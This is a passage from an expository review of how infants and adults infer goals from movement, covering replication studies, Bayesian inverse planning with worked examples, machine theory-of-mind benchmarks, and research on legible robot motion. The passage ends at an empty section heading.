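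Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, also think children begin with explanations of this kind, and point to the trouble young children have with mistaken beliefs. In a classic test, Max does not see someone move his chocolate, and children are asked where he will look for it. Until about age four, they name the place where the chocolate really is. Unlike Csibra and Gergely, Perner and colleagues think an action makes sense only if its goal is worth having in some way, so efficiency alone is not enough.

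The best evidence for a richer reading comes from infants who take account of what a person can see. In a study that Woo and colleagues cite, someone reached for one object without having seen a second. When she could later see both objects, 6-month-olds did not expect her to reach for the first again. They seem to have understood that her earlier reach was not a choice between the two. In another study, 10-month-olds who saw an agent make more effort to reach one goal than another inferred that it valued the first more.

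Perner and colleagues suggest that the first result can be explained without assuming that infants attribute mental states to others. Whether an object is in someone's field of view is a fact about the scene, so an infant could learn that people act only on things in view. The second result might likewise concern how good the goal is for the agent. These explanations work less well for actions based on a false belief, so studies that appeared to show infants predicting such actions were especially important evidence for the view that infants do attribute mental states.

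A third view is that even the simpler account overstates what infants understand. Uithol and Paulus (2014) argue in *What do infants understand of others' action?* that what researchers call "action understanding" is a mixture of association and prediction mechanisms. For example, an infant might link a particular hand with a particular toy, or learn that hands usually move in straight lines.

The second association cannot by itself explain Liu and colleagues' results. If infants merely found curved reaches unusual, the control group should have looked longer at them too. A more complicated set of associations, in which hands curve when something is in the way, would fit the results. But as such associations include more about obstacles and outcomes, their predictions get closer to those of the teleological account, and the two become harder to tell apart by experiment.

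### How reliable looking times are

Critics have argued that looking-time results are mostly noise from small samples, or that infants simply look longer at anything visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested both objections with 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies were about people and other agents, and others were about physical objects, such as a ball that hovers in mid-air.

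Each study compared three trials: the last showing of the familiar event, the first showing of an expected event, and the first showing of an unexpected event. The expected event still looked new in some way, such as a straight path where there had been a jump, so any increase in looking from the first trial to the second measures the response to visual novelty. Any further increase in the third trial measures the response to the event being unexpected.

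Infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than at the familiar one, and 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, an increase of about 25%. Their responses to visual change and to unexpected events also varied independently. Infants who lost interest quickly in the familiar event reacted more strongly to visual change, but not to unexpected events. This is good evidence that visual novelty does not fully explain why infants look longer at unexpected events.

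The effect of an unexpected event is small, at 0.29 standard deviations. One test suggested that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, but another found no sign of this. Correcting for missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.17 or 0.23, depending on the method. If the true effect is this small, a study of 20 infants will often miss it, and a study that detects it will tend to overestimate it. The average also cannot resolve the dispute about minds, because it shows only that infants found certain events unexpected, not why.

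### What failed to replicate

Another method records where infants look before an action is complete, and its results have replicated less well. A 2012 study reported that when two toys swap places, 11-month-olds look ahead to the toy the hand had taken before. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) repeated the experiment in several laboratories and found that infants instead anticipate that the hand will follow its old path. This counts against the eye-tracking results that Robson and Kuhlmeier describe, and it is the replication failure that bears most directly on goal attribution.

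A failure to predict in time where a hand will go does not contradict the looking-time results outright, since an infant may still notice afterwards that the hand went to the wrong toy. Butterfill counts such disagreements between measures as a second puzzle. The difference between predicting an action and noticing it afterwards matters in practice, because a pedestrian needs to predict a robot's turn and gains little from being surprised by it.

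The false-belief result has also failed to replicate. In the original 2007 study, a woman behind a panel with two windows watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. The puppet removed the ball while she was turned away. Most of the 20 two-year-olds in the analysis then looked at the window by the box where she should still have expected the ball.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original films. Two of the original researchers took part. The toddlers first saw a practice trial in which the woman knew where the ball was, and only 49 of the 90 who provided usable data looked ahead to the correct window. Of those 49, 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief trial, which is no better than chance. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018),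 in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, report that two earlier attempts, with 48 and 78 children, had also failed.

Even in the practice trials, which involved no false belief, the films did not reliably get toddlers to predict an ordinary reach for a ball, so they cannot test whether toddlers track beliefs. Kampis and colleagues conclude that their results neither support nor refute such an ability in infants. The richer reading has lost an important piece of evidence, which the simpler account never depended on.

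In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back down. This finding also failed to replicate. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues tested 1,018 infants in many laboratories for *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* and included 567 in the analysis. They found that 49.34% of infants chose the helper, almost exactly what chance would give.

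To prefer the helper, an infant has to see what the climber is trying to do, recognise that one character helps, like that character better for it, and express this in her choice. The null result does not show which step failed. It weakens the claim that infants prefer helpers, so researchers can no longer cite that preference as indirect evidence that infants see the climber's goal. It does not settle whether infants see the goal, because they could see it and still not care who helps.

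There seems to be no direct replication of Woodward's reaching study or of the jumping circle, using the original looking-time method, that is as large as the helper study's replication. The largest contribution to Kunin and colleagues' analysis was a 2023 paper that tested similar ideas about goals and efficiency with 336 infants. The evidence for goal attribution therefore consists of many fairly small studies with varied designs that mostly agree. That is stronger than a single famous result, but a replication on that larger scale could still change the conclusion.

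### From infants to adults

If infants look for goals within months of birth, adults are unlikely to stop doing so just because someone tells them that a robot has no desires. But a habit that starts early can still lead people to see goals that aren't there. The small circle in the jumping experiment had no goal, because an animator had drawn its path.

The habit of inferring a goal from movement works well with people, because someone who takes the shortest way around an obstacle to a cup usually wants the cup. In a machine, the same movement may come from a planner with the cup as its target, from a fixed sequence that would run even if the cup were missing, or from a person with a remote control. An onlooker who sees only the movement will tend to infer the same goal in all three cases. To find out when that inference is right, researchers have to compare it with what controls the machine.

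## How an observer can work out a goal from an action

The infant studies suggest that people infer a goal by working out which goal would make a movement efficient. Researchers have turned this idea into a calculation called inverse planning, which starts with an action and looks for the goal that would have made it a sensible choice. It is called inverse because ordinary planning goes from a goal to an action. The calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, so it also shows how sure an observer should be when she has seen only the start of a movement.

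### From efficiency to probability

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before anything moved. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal is to move this way. P(goal | action) is how likely the goal is after the observer has seen the movement. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, she calculates the right-hand side for each goal she is considering, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

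The efficiency principle supplies the middle term:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost is the total effort of reaching the goal by a route that starts with this action. In the simplest case, it is the distance. The expression exp(*x*) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If β is 1, each extra unit of cost makes an action about 2.718 times less likely.

The parameter β (beta) describes how rational the observer assumes the agent is. At β = 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows it takes the most efficient route more reliably. The observer must allow for some error, because if it assumed that agents always took the most efficient route, a single step to one side would rule out every goal.

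### Two cups

Suppose a hand starts at the point (0, 0), and two cups stand at (−3, 4) and (3, 4). Each cup is 5 units away, and the observer thinks both are equally likely to be the goal. The hand moves one unit straight towards the right cup, to (0.6, 0.8). It is now 4 units from the right cup and √(3.6² + 3.2²), or about 4.82 units, from the left one.

If the right cup is the goal, the whole route will be at least 1 + 4 = 5 units long, which is the shortest possible. If the left cup is the goal, it will be at least 1 + 4.82 = 5.82 units. The prior probabilities are equal and cancel out, so with β = 1:

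P(right cup | movement) = exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + exp(−5.82)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.82)) ≈ 0.69

The probability depends only on the 0.82 units the hand would have wasted if it were going to the left cup. (If the cups were at different distances, the observer would compare each route with the shortest route to the same cup. Otherwise the nearer cup would always have an advantage.) When the hand is halfway to the right cup, the wasted distance is 2.42 units and the probability rises to 0.92.

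The observer's confidence also depends on how rational she takes the agent to be.

| β | Probability of the right cup after one unit | Probability halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Her prior knowledge matters too. If she had initially thought the left cup was three times as likely as the right, perhaps because only the left one has coffee in it, she would give the right cup a probability of only 0.43 after one unit (with β = 1) and 0.79 halfway.

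The positions of the cups limit how much a movement can reveal. If they were 5 units ahead but only one unit apart, the first unit of a straight reach would raise the probability of the right cup from 0.50 to just 0.51. A straight reach is then efficient but ambiguous, and curving at the start would make the goal clearer, as Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*.

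### How well the calculation matches people's judgements

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared such calculations with adults' judgements. Sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

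A was in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, behind a wall that rose from the bottom edge. When the wall was solid, an alien going round the top could have been heading for either, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, people who saw the same path rated B much less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. People's judgements therefore depended on a route the alien could have taken but did not, as the formula predicts.

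Some aliens went round the wall despite the gap and then turned towards B after all. The simplest model assumes a single fixed goal, so it can only treat such a path as noise. Baker and colleagues tried two richer models, one where the goal can change and one where the agent may make a stop before its final goal. They also tested a simple rule that ignores the earlier path and picks whatever the alien last moved towards.

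In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien's past routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting place. The table shows the correlation between each model's answers and people's average answers, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Future route |
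|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but in the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well as the best model, because all the models gave similar answers for most of the animations. They differed mainly when the alien's latest step was ambiguous but its earlier path was not. For example, an alien that had gone round a wall with a gap might then take a step that led equally towards A and B. People still thought A was nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule rated the two about the same. People evidently use the whole path, although only a small share of the animations in that experiment show this.

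The third experiment separates the models more clearly. People expected an alien to make a detour from a new starting place if its earlier routes had made long detours through the same spot, especially if those routes had started in different places. The model with stops predicts this because it assigns a lower initial probability to goals with an extra stop, so it infers a stop only when the detours would otherwise be too much of a coincidence.

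No single model matched people's answers best in all three comparisons. An observer who sees an agent take an odd path has to decide whether the agent is clumsy, has changed its mind or had an errand on the way. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a situation. In support, they calculated that the model that best explained the aliens' paths in each experiment was also the one that best matched people's answers.

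The models assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so they cannot account for someone who walks to a shop without knowing that it is closed. Baker and colleagues also supplied the cost of each move instead of testing what costs people had in mind. They told participants that the dots were intelligent and had goals, so the experiments do not explain when people see a goal in a moving object.

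A close match also does not show that people do this calculation in their heads. They might instead imagine what they would do in the alien's place, which would give the same answers if their own planning is roughly efficient. Baker and colleagues say their models fit either account.

### Weighing value against cost

Agents do not always pursue the nearest goal. Someone who walks past a coffee machine to a café two streets away presumably likes the café's coffee more. To capture this, researchers assume that agents maximise utility, which is the reward of reaching a goal minus the cost of getting there:

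U = R − C

If the machine's coffee has a reward of 1 and costs 2 units of effort, its utility is −1. If the café's coffee has a reward of 5 and costs 3, its utility is 2, so she goes to the café. An observer who sees only the walk can use Bayes' rule again to work back to the rewards and costs:

P(*R*, *C* | action) ∝ P(action | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether infants reason this way. In the first experiment, 24 infants watched an animated character that could jump over a barrier to reach one of two other characters. To reach the first, it jumped a low barrier but turned back from a medium one. To reach the second, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one.

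Suppose the three barriers take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump, and the character jumps only when the reward is greater than the effort. The first target must then be worth between 1 and 2 units, and the second between 2 and 3. If both targets are equally far away with no barriers, the character should choose the second. Infants looked longer when it chose the first, which suggests they had expected it to choose the second.

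High barriers also require longer and faster jumps, so infants might have responded to the distance or speed instead of the effort. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness, which controlled for distance and speed, and with trenches of different widths, which involved no climbing.

| Obstacle | Infants | Looking time when the character chose the less valued target | Looking time when it chose the more valued target |
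|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Trenches | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

The character approached each target equally often and for equally long, so infants could not have learned its preference by counting or timing its visits. The difference was statistically significant in all three experiments, which together are more convincing than any one alone. But the more valued target always had the larger obstacles. An infant who merely expected the character to return to the target with the larger obstacles would have reacted the same way, without weighing reward against effort.

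Liu and colleagues compared several models of what infants might be doing. Only the model that included both rewards and costs explained these results together with earlier findings. The researchers leave open what infants count as a cost. It could be the effort an agent feels or the physical force a movement takes. In the trench experiment, it could also have been danger, because infants first saw a ball fall into each trench and shatter.

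*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a computer model of the barrier experiment that combines physics and psychology. Separate programs simulate the physics of the character's body and model the psychology of its choices. Together they infer which target the character prefers and then predict the choice that infants expected. This shows that the two kinds of knowledge are enough to produce the prediction, but not that infants produce it that way.

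### Why one action fits many goals

Baker and colleagues note that an infinite number of goals can explain any behaviour, because one can always add another stop to the goal to fit another bend in the agent's path. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper problem. An observer who does not know how competent an agent is has to infer both what the agent wants and how well it pursues that, and many combinations of the two lead to exactly the same behaviour.

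Suppose a woman reaches for the right cup. Here are three explanations.

| What the cups are worth to her | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Right 1, left 0 | Takes the cup worth most | Reaches for the right cup |
| Right −1, left 0 | Takes the cup worth least | Reaches for the right cup |
| Both 0 | Reaches right out of habit, whatever the cups are worth | Reaches for the right cup |

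Someone who wanted to help her should pass her the right cup if the first explanation is correct, the left cup if the second is, and either cup if the third is. Watching her for longer would not settle the question, because an observer can explain whatever she does next equally well by reversing all her values and supposing that she always chooses the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot reject the second explanation, absurd as it seems, for being more complicated than the first. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and reversing both the values and the way of choosing adds very little to a program. The third explanation may even be simpler than the truth, since it only lists what she does, while a realistic account would have to describe her wishes, biases and lapses of memory. Part of the argument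 is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. But they make a strong case that an observer needs some assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, and that this assumption cannot come from the behaviour alone.

The two-cups calculation makes such an assumption by taking β to be positive. If β were −1, the agent would prefer less efficient routes, and after one unit of movement the probability that the right cup is the goal would be 0.31 instead of 0.69.

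In everyday life the problem is less serious than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share many of the necessary assumptions. But these assumptions can change with what people know about the agent. In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, participants read that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. In the model with changing goals, the value of β that best matched people's answers fell from 2.0 to 0.5. This may be because people thought the aliens were more erratic, although judging a goal in hindsight was also a harder task.

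An observer who assumes that β is not negative can estimate it from experience. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that infers an agent's competence and preferences together over several trials. If the agent keeps making pointless detours, the model lowers its estimate of β and no longer predicts efficient movement. The infants who saw a circle jump when nothing was in its way may have done something similar, since they later had no expectation about which path it would take.

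### Testing machines on the inferences infants make

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their model for a test that compares machines with infants. That test, from *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021), adapts the infant experiments into animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. It shows a machine eight short videos of an agent and then a pair of possible endings, one of which should be more surprising. The machine's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates that ending as more surprising, so guessing gives 50%.

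Two years later, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). The table compares the infants with three neural networks from the original paper and with the Bayesian model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

| What the observer should expect | Neural networks | Bayesian model | 11-month-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the same object, not the same place | 26 to 48% | 99.7% | Looked longer at the surprising ending |
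| A new agent need not share the first one's preference | 48 to 50% | 99.2% | No reliable difference |
| The agent may choose another object if a wall surrounds its favourite | 74 to 82% | 99.7% | No reliable difference |
| The agent stops making a detour once it is unnecessary | 93 to 99% | 94.9% | Looked longer at the surprising ending |

The networks had learned from thousands of practice videos that agents take short paths. But they tended to predict that an agent would go to the closer object, even after they had been shown it choosing the other one eight times. Two of the three networks also predicted efficient movement from agents that had moved inefficiently from the start.

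Judged by the benchmark's answers, the Bayesian model did better than the infants on two of the tasks. Those answers come from earlier studies, many of which used real people or figures with faces. Stojnić and colleagues used shapes without eyes or limbs, seen from above, which may have made the harder inferences too difficult for the infants. A machine that scores 99% on these tasks therefore may not reason as an infant does.

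Neural networks have since improved. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) report in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* the best results up to then on three of the benchmark's five groups of tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. These gains must be over other neural networks, because the Bayesian model's scores were already too high to improve by that much. All of these networks were built for the benchmark, so their scores are a poor guide to what today's large general-purpose models can do.

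The Bayesian model succeeds largely because its designers gave it the exact position of every object, the possible moves and the effort each one takes, and built in the assumption that agents have preferences. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar advantage in a newer test with simulated agents that take nearly the shortest route to their goals. Given the complete path, a Bayesian model identified the goal in 93.1% of cases and a neural network in 55.56%. The paper attributes the gap to the Bayesian model's built-in information about how the agents move. In a simulation this information is correct because programmers made the agents move that way, but a person watching an unfamiliar robot has to guess how it moves.

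## Planning movements that reveal a goal

A robot that can calculate what goal an observer will infer from a movement can also choose movements that help the observer infer the right one. Its planner applies this calculation to possible paths and gives priority to those that make the true goal seem probable early in the movement.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if it helps an observer who does not know the goal to infer it. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the two properties to handwriting. People write carefully in a note that someone else has to read, but a friend would be surprised to find the same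 careful handwriting in their diary, where they write in whatever way takes the least effort.

### Scoring a path

If the observer expects the robot to be efficient, the most predictable movement is the most efficient path to the goal. In the example with two cups, that is the 5-unit straight line to the right cup.

Suppose the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), before heading straight for the cup. At (1, 0), it is √20 ≈ 4.47 units from the right cup and √32 ≈ 5.66 units from the left one. With β = 1, the probability that the right cup is the goal is 0.77, compared with 0.69 after one unit of the straight reach. The whole path is 5.47 units long, about 9% longer than the straight one.

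To compare whole paths, Dragan and Srinivasa take a weighted average of this probability over time:

legibility = Σ *f*(*t*) × P(true goal | path up to *t*) ÷ Σ *f*(*t*)

The weight *f*(*t*) is largest at the start and shrinks as the movement goes on. Any path that ends at the right cup eventually reveals the goal, but a person can only use that information if she gets it in time to act. One choice for *f*(*t*) is the time remaining, *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the movement. The table applies weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the two paths.

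| Distance moved | Weight | Straight reach | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 units | 3 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 units | 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 units | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.86 |

By the third unit, the straight reach is slightly clearer because the hand is closer to the cup. With equal weights, the sideways path would still score higher, but by about 0.02 instead of 0.03.

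A real planner adjusts a single path rather than choosing between two ready-made ones. It starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly shifts the points along it in whatever direction raises the score, so the path gradually bends away from the other object. Animators call this exaggeration, and it is one of their basic principles. Dragan and Srinivasa's planner exaggerates as a result of raising the score, without being explicitly programmed to do so.

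The closer together two objects are, the more the path has to bend. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since any bend would point towards a neighbour. If an obstacle is on the side away from the other object, the planner moves the hand closer to the obstacle than people would expect, which is a drawback if they are also judging whether the robot is safe.

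### The first user studies

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether predictability and legibility really are different properties. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects close together. Each of the three had one path that scored higher for predictability and another that scored higher for legibility.

Some participants, who knew the goal, drew the path they expected, then watched both videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched that path. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. This held for the dot and the human but not for HERB.

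Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. Wrong answers scored 0, and right answers scored higher the earlier they came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while guessing at random times would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The formula gave HERB's two paths similar legibility values, 0.67 and 0.63, so a large effect would have been surprising.

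### Too much exaggeration

The score alone sets no limit on how far a planner should bend the path. The observer's calculation compares the cups only with each other, so effort the hand has already wasted counts equally against both and cancels out. If the hand moved 10 units to the right before turning back, the formula would give the right cup a probability of 0.996, although the whole path would be more than three times as long as necessary. A person watching would probably conclude that the robot was faulty or had a different goal, but the formula includes only the two cups as possibilities.

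In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit how inefficient the path can be, and call this limit a trust region. The planner looks for the most legible path within this limit. If the hand may travel at most 10% further than it would in a straight line, for example, it can go one unit sideways but not two, because two would make the path 22% longer.

In an experiment to find a good cap, people watched slow videos of a moving dot. The dot either took the lowest-cost path or followed a path limited by one of six caps, from 10 to 320 in the planner's units of cost. In the 297 usable responses, legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. It was expected to fall again at the highest caps, but it did not fall significantly. With a very loose cap, people either answered almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived, which suggested that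 the middle of the path was confusing.

In a further test of this, 90 more people saw only the first half of a path. They guessed the dot's goal better and felt more confident with a cap of 40 than with either the most efficient path or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither object. The best cap for this dot may not be the best for other robots and scenes, so a designer has to find it again by testing.

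### Making tea with a robot

People who work with a robot have their own tasks to do while they guess its goal. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with HERB. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person gathered the ingredients for that colour. Everyone worked with three planners. One produced legible movements, one produced predictable movements, and one searched partly at random for any path that avoided collisions. The researchers chose particularly misleading examples of the partly random movements, which partly explains that planner's poor results.

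In the main test, two cups stood close together. People worked out the colour 33% sooner with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a straight reach was already clear.

The time saved did not reliably carry over to the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible movement, but the average difference was not significant. Some guessed the right cup early, then slowed down to look back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible planner, but ratings of fluency, trust and comfort were about the same for legible and predictable movement.

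People also rated the legible movements as at least as predictable as the straight ones, and some described the straight reach as inefficient or as starting towards the wrong cup. They seem to have decided that they would have expected the movement that helped them. When 16 other people compared the two movements on video without having to work out a goal, they said the straight reach was closer to what they expected about 70% of the time. A questionnaire given after a joint task may therefore fail to separate legibility from predictability.

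### Comparing the scores with people's guesses

Roboticists have since proposed many other legibility scores, and have usually evaluated them by comparing their own planner with one other. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) instead designed a fixed set of movements by hand, measured how often people guessed the goal of each correctly, and checked ten scores against the results.

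Their first set was eight movements by a real robot arm towards one of three objects. They showed 640 people videos that stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along, or at the end. Most of the scores had a correlation of around 0.5 with people's success at guessing the object. The scores that rewarded short paths had negative correlations, because videos that stopped later showed more of the path, which improved people's guesses but lowered these scores. The stopping point probably also explains part of the positive correlations, since any score that rises as the hand gets nearer the object will correlate to some extent with people's success.

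Their second set tested viewing angle with 102 people and a simulated arm. How often people guessed correctly depended on where the camera stood, but eight of the ten scores did not take its position into account. The score from Dragan's group was higher for the straighter of the two movements, while people found the other one clearer. A comparison of only two movements shows that the score can be wrong but not how often.

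A score by Bodden and colleagues, based on the hand's direction of movement, did best among those a computer can calculate alone. One other score did better, but it consists largely of people's actual guesses, so using it takes as much work as running the experiment.

### Crowded tables

Most of these tests used two to four objects, while a workbench may hold dozens. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people sat in front of real robots that reached for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 crowded together. Each robot paused twice on the way, and each time people ranked their five best guesses at its target.

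The researchers compared Bodden's planner with a new one that moves the hand as if the target attracted it and every other object repelled it. With 5 objects, the two planners did about equally well. With 20, people's guesses were further from the target for both, but significantly less so for the new planner. Even then, people were unsure after the first part of the movement.

Some of the decline was unavoidable, because random guesses are right less often with 20 objects than with 5. Results on a tidy table did not predict which planner would do better on a crowded one. Participants also disliked the new planner's sharp turns, and many asked for straight lines, which the experiment did not include.

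### Adjusting how much a movement reveals

A robot does not always need to move as legibly as possible. If nobody is watching, for example, the extra distance of a legible path is wasted. Shi and colleagues built a planner with a setting that ranges from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). The planner uses a diffusion model, which generates a path by starting from random noise and refining it step by step.

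The planner was trained on many curved paths to each goal, ranked by a formula that gives the most weight to early positions. One model learned to produce a path for any requested rank, and a second model turns that path into arm movements. In simulation, changing the legibility setting changed the score smoothly. At the most legible setting, the planner did about as well as an earlier one designed only for legibility. All the tests had only two possible targets. No people took part, so it is unknown whether a person would notice the difference between settings of, say, 0.4 and 0.8.

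### Correcting a robot

Legible movement might also help people who supervise a robot see a mistake coming and stop it. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm as it put 64 coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm to the right place when necessary. The arm moved legibly, predictably or in a way that hid its goal, and it headed for the right hole in either 25% or 75% of trials.

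Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed a mistake or corrected the robot needlessly. The robot's competence significantly affected both, in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. People missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes, but only 2.8% of the competent one's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successful movements and 9.8% of the competent one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

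Timing may explain why legibility did not help. Whether the movement was legible or predictable, people typically stepped in when only 4 to 16% of the path was left, and by then the goal is obvious even from a straight reach. With ten people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

People who put more physical effort into a correction usually placed the shape more precisely. The one difference legibility made was that this link was weaker when the incompetent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably. A robot that learns from corrections would therefore sometimes learn the wrong thing if it treated a hard push as a careful one.

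### Anticipation, pointing and flight

A cartoon character crouches before it jumps. Animators call this anticipation, and some roboticists applied the principle to their robots' movements before the legibility score existed. The score similarly rewards movements that give information early. Designers who use it don't have to invent a suitable gesture for every task, but it only rewards cues that distinguish between the goals in its list. It would not reward a crouch that shows a jump is coming but not where the character will land.

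The calculation has uses beyond reaching. Dragan and Srinivasa mention versions for the flight of small drones and for pointing gestures, in which the robot chooses the arm position that most clearly distinguishes one object from its neighbours. Stefanie Tellex and colleagues used the same mathematics to choose the wording of a robot's requests for help.

### Movements that teach

A demonstrator often wants to convey more than her next goal. Someone who shows a child how to tie a shoe slows down, exaggerates and repeats the difficult part. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes this as planning for two results at once, a tied shoe and a child who knows how to tie it. In the paper's model, the demonstrator predicts what an observer would infer if the observer assumed that every action was an efficient step towards a practical goal. She then chooses actions that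 lead this observer to the correct conclusions.

They tested the model with a computer game in which 58 people moved a dot across orange, purple and blue tiles to a goal. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, and players knew which colours were safe. Half of the players only had to reach the goal, while the other half also had to show a partner which colours were safe. When orange and blue were both safe, for example, a player with no partner would cross whichever lay on the shortest route, but one with a partner would often take a detour to cross both.

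Other people then watched the recordings and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the player had been trying to show something. The odds rose by a further 14% when the researchers told the observers that the player was trying to communicate.

In the second game, green tiles could carry the player over the next tile. "Strong" green tiles did this three times in four and "weak" ones once in four. Players lost 10 points if they landed on a red tile, so jumping towards one lost 2.5 points on average from a strong tile and 7.5 from a weak one. Players who had to show a partner which kind they had took more of these risky jumps. This makes sense only if they expected the partner to think about their intentions, since safe jumps would have shown just as well how often the tiles worked. An observer who sees someone risk 10 points can infer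 that the tile is probably strong, even if the jump fails. The demonstrations meant for a partner more than doubled the odds that an observer answered correctly, but this time knowing that the demonstrations were meant to inform made no difference.

Young children can also respond to a sign that a demonstration is for them. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips while tidying up. Four-year-olds then tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block deliberately but without addressing them. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

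A robot that bends its path to reveal its goal is partly doing a task and partly showing what the task is. Dragan's formula assumes that the observer expects the robot only to move efficiently and does not suspect that it is bending its path to inform her. Some people do suspect this, such as the participant in the tea experiment who said it was almost as if the robot had pointed at the cup before reaching for it. Such an observer could learn the goal from a smaller bend, just as Ho's observers learned more when they knew that someone was trying to inform them.

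Movement can also convey what a robot is trying and failing to do. In 2018, Minae Kwon and colleagues planned such movements by searching for the one within the robot's physical limits that was most similar to a successful attempt. A robot too weak to lift a full pot could grip it and start a lifting movement instead of standing still, so that a person could see both the goal and why the robot failed. Designers should test whether people read such attempts correctly, since the toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment rarely finished an action that mechanical pincers had failed to complete.

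### When the model of the observer is wrong

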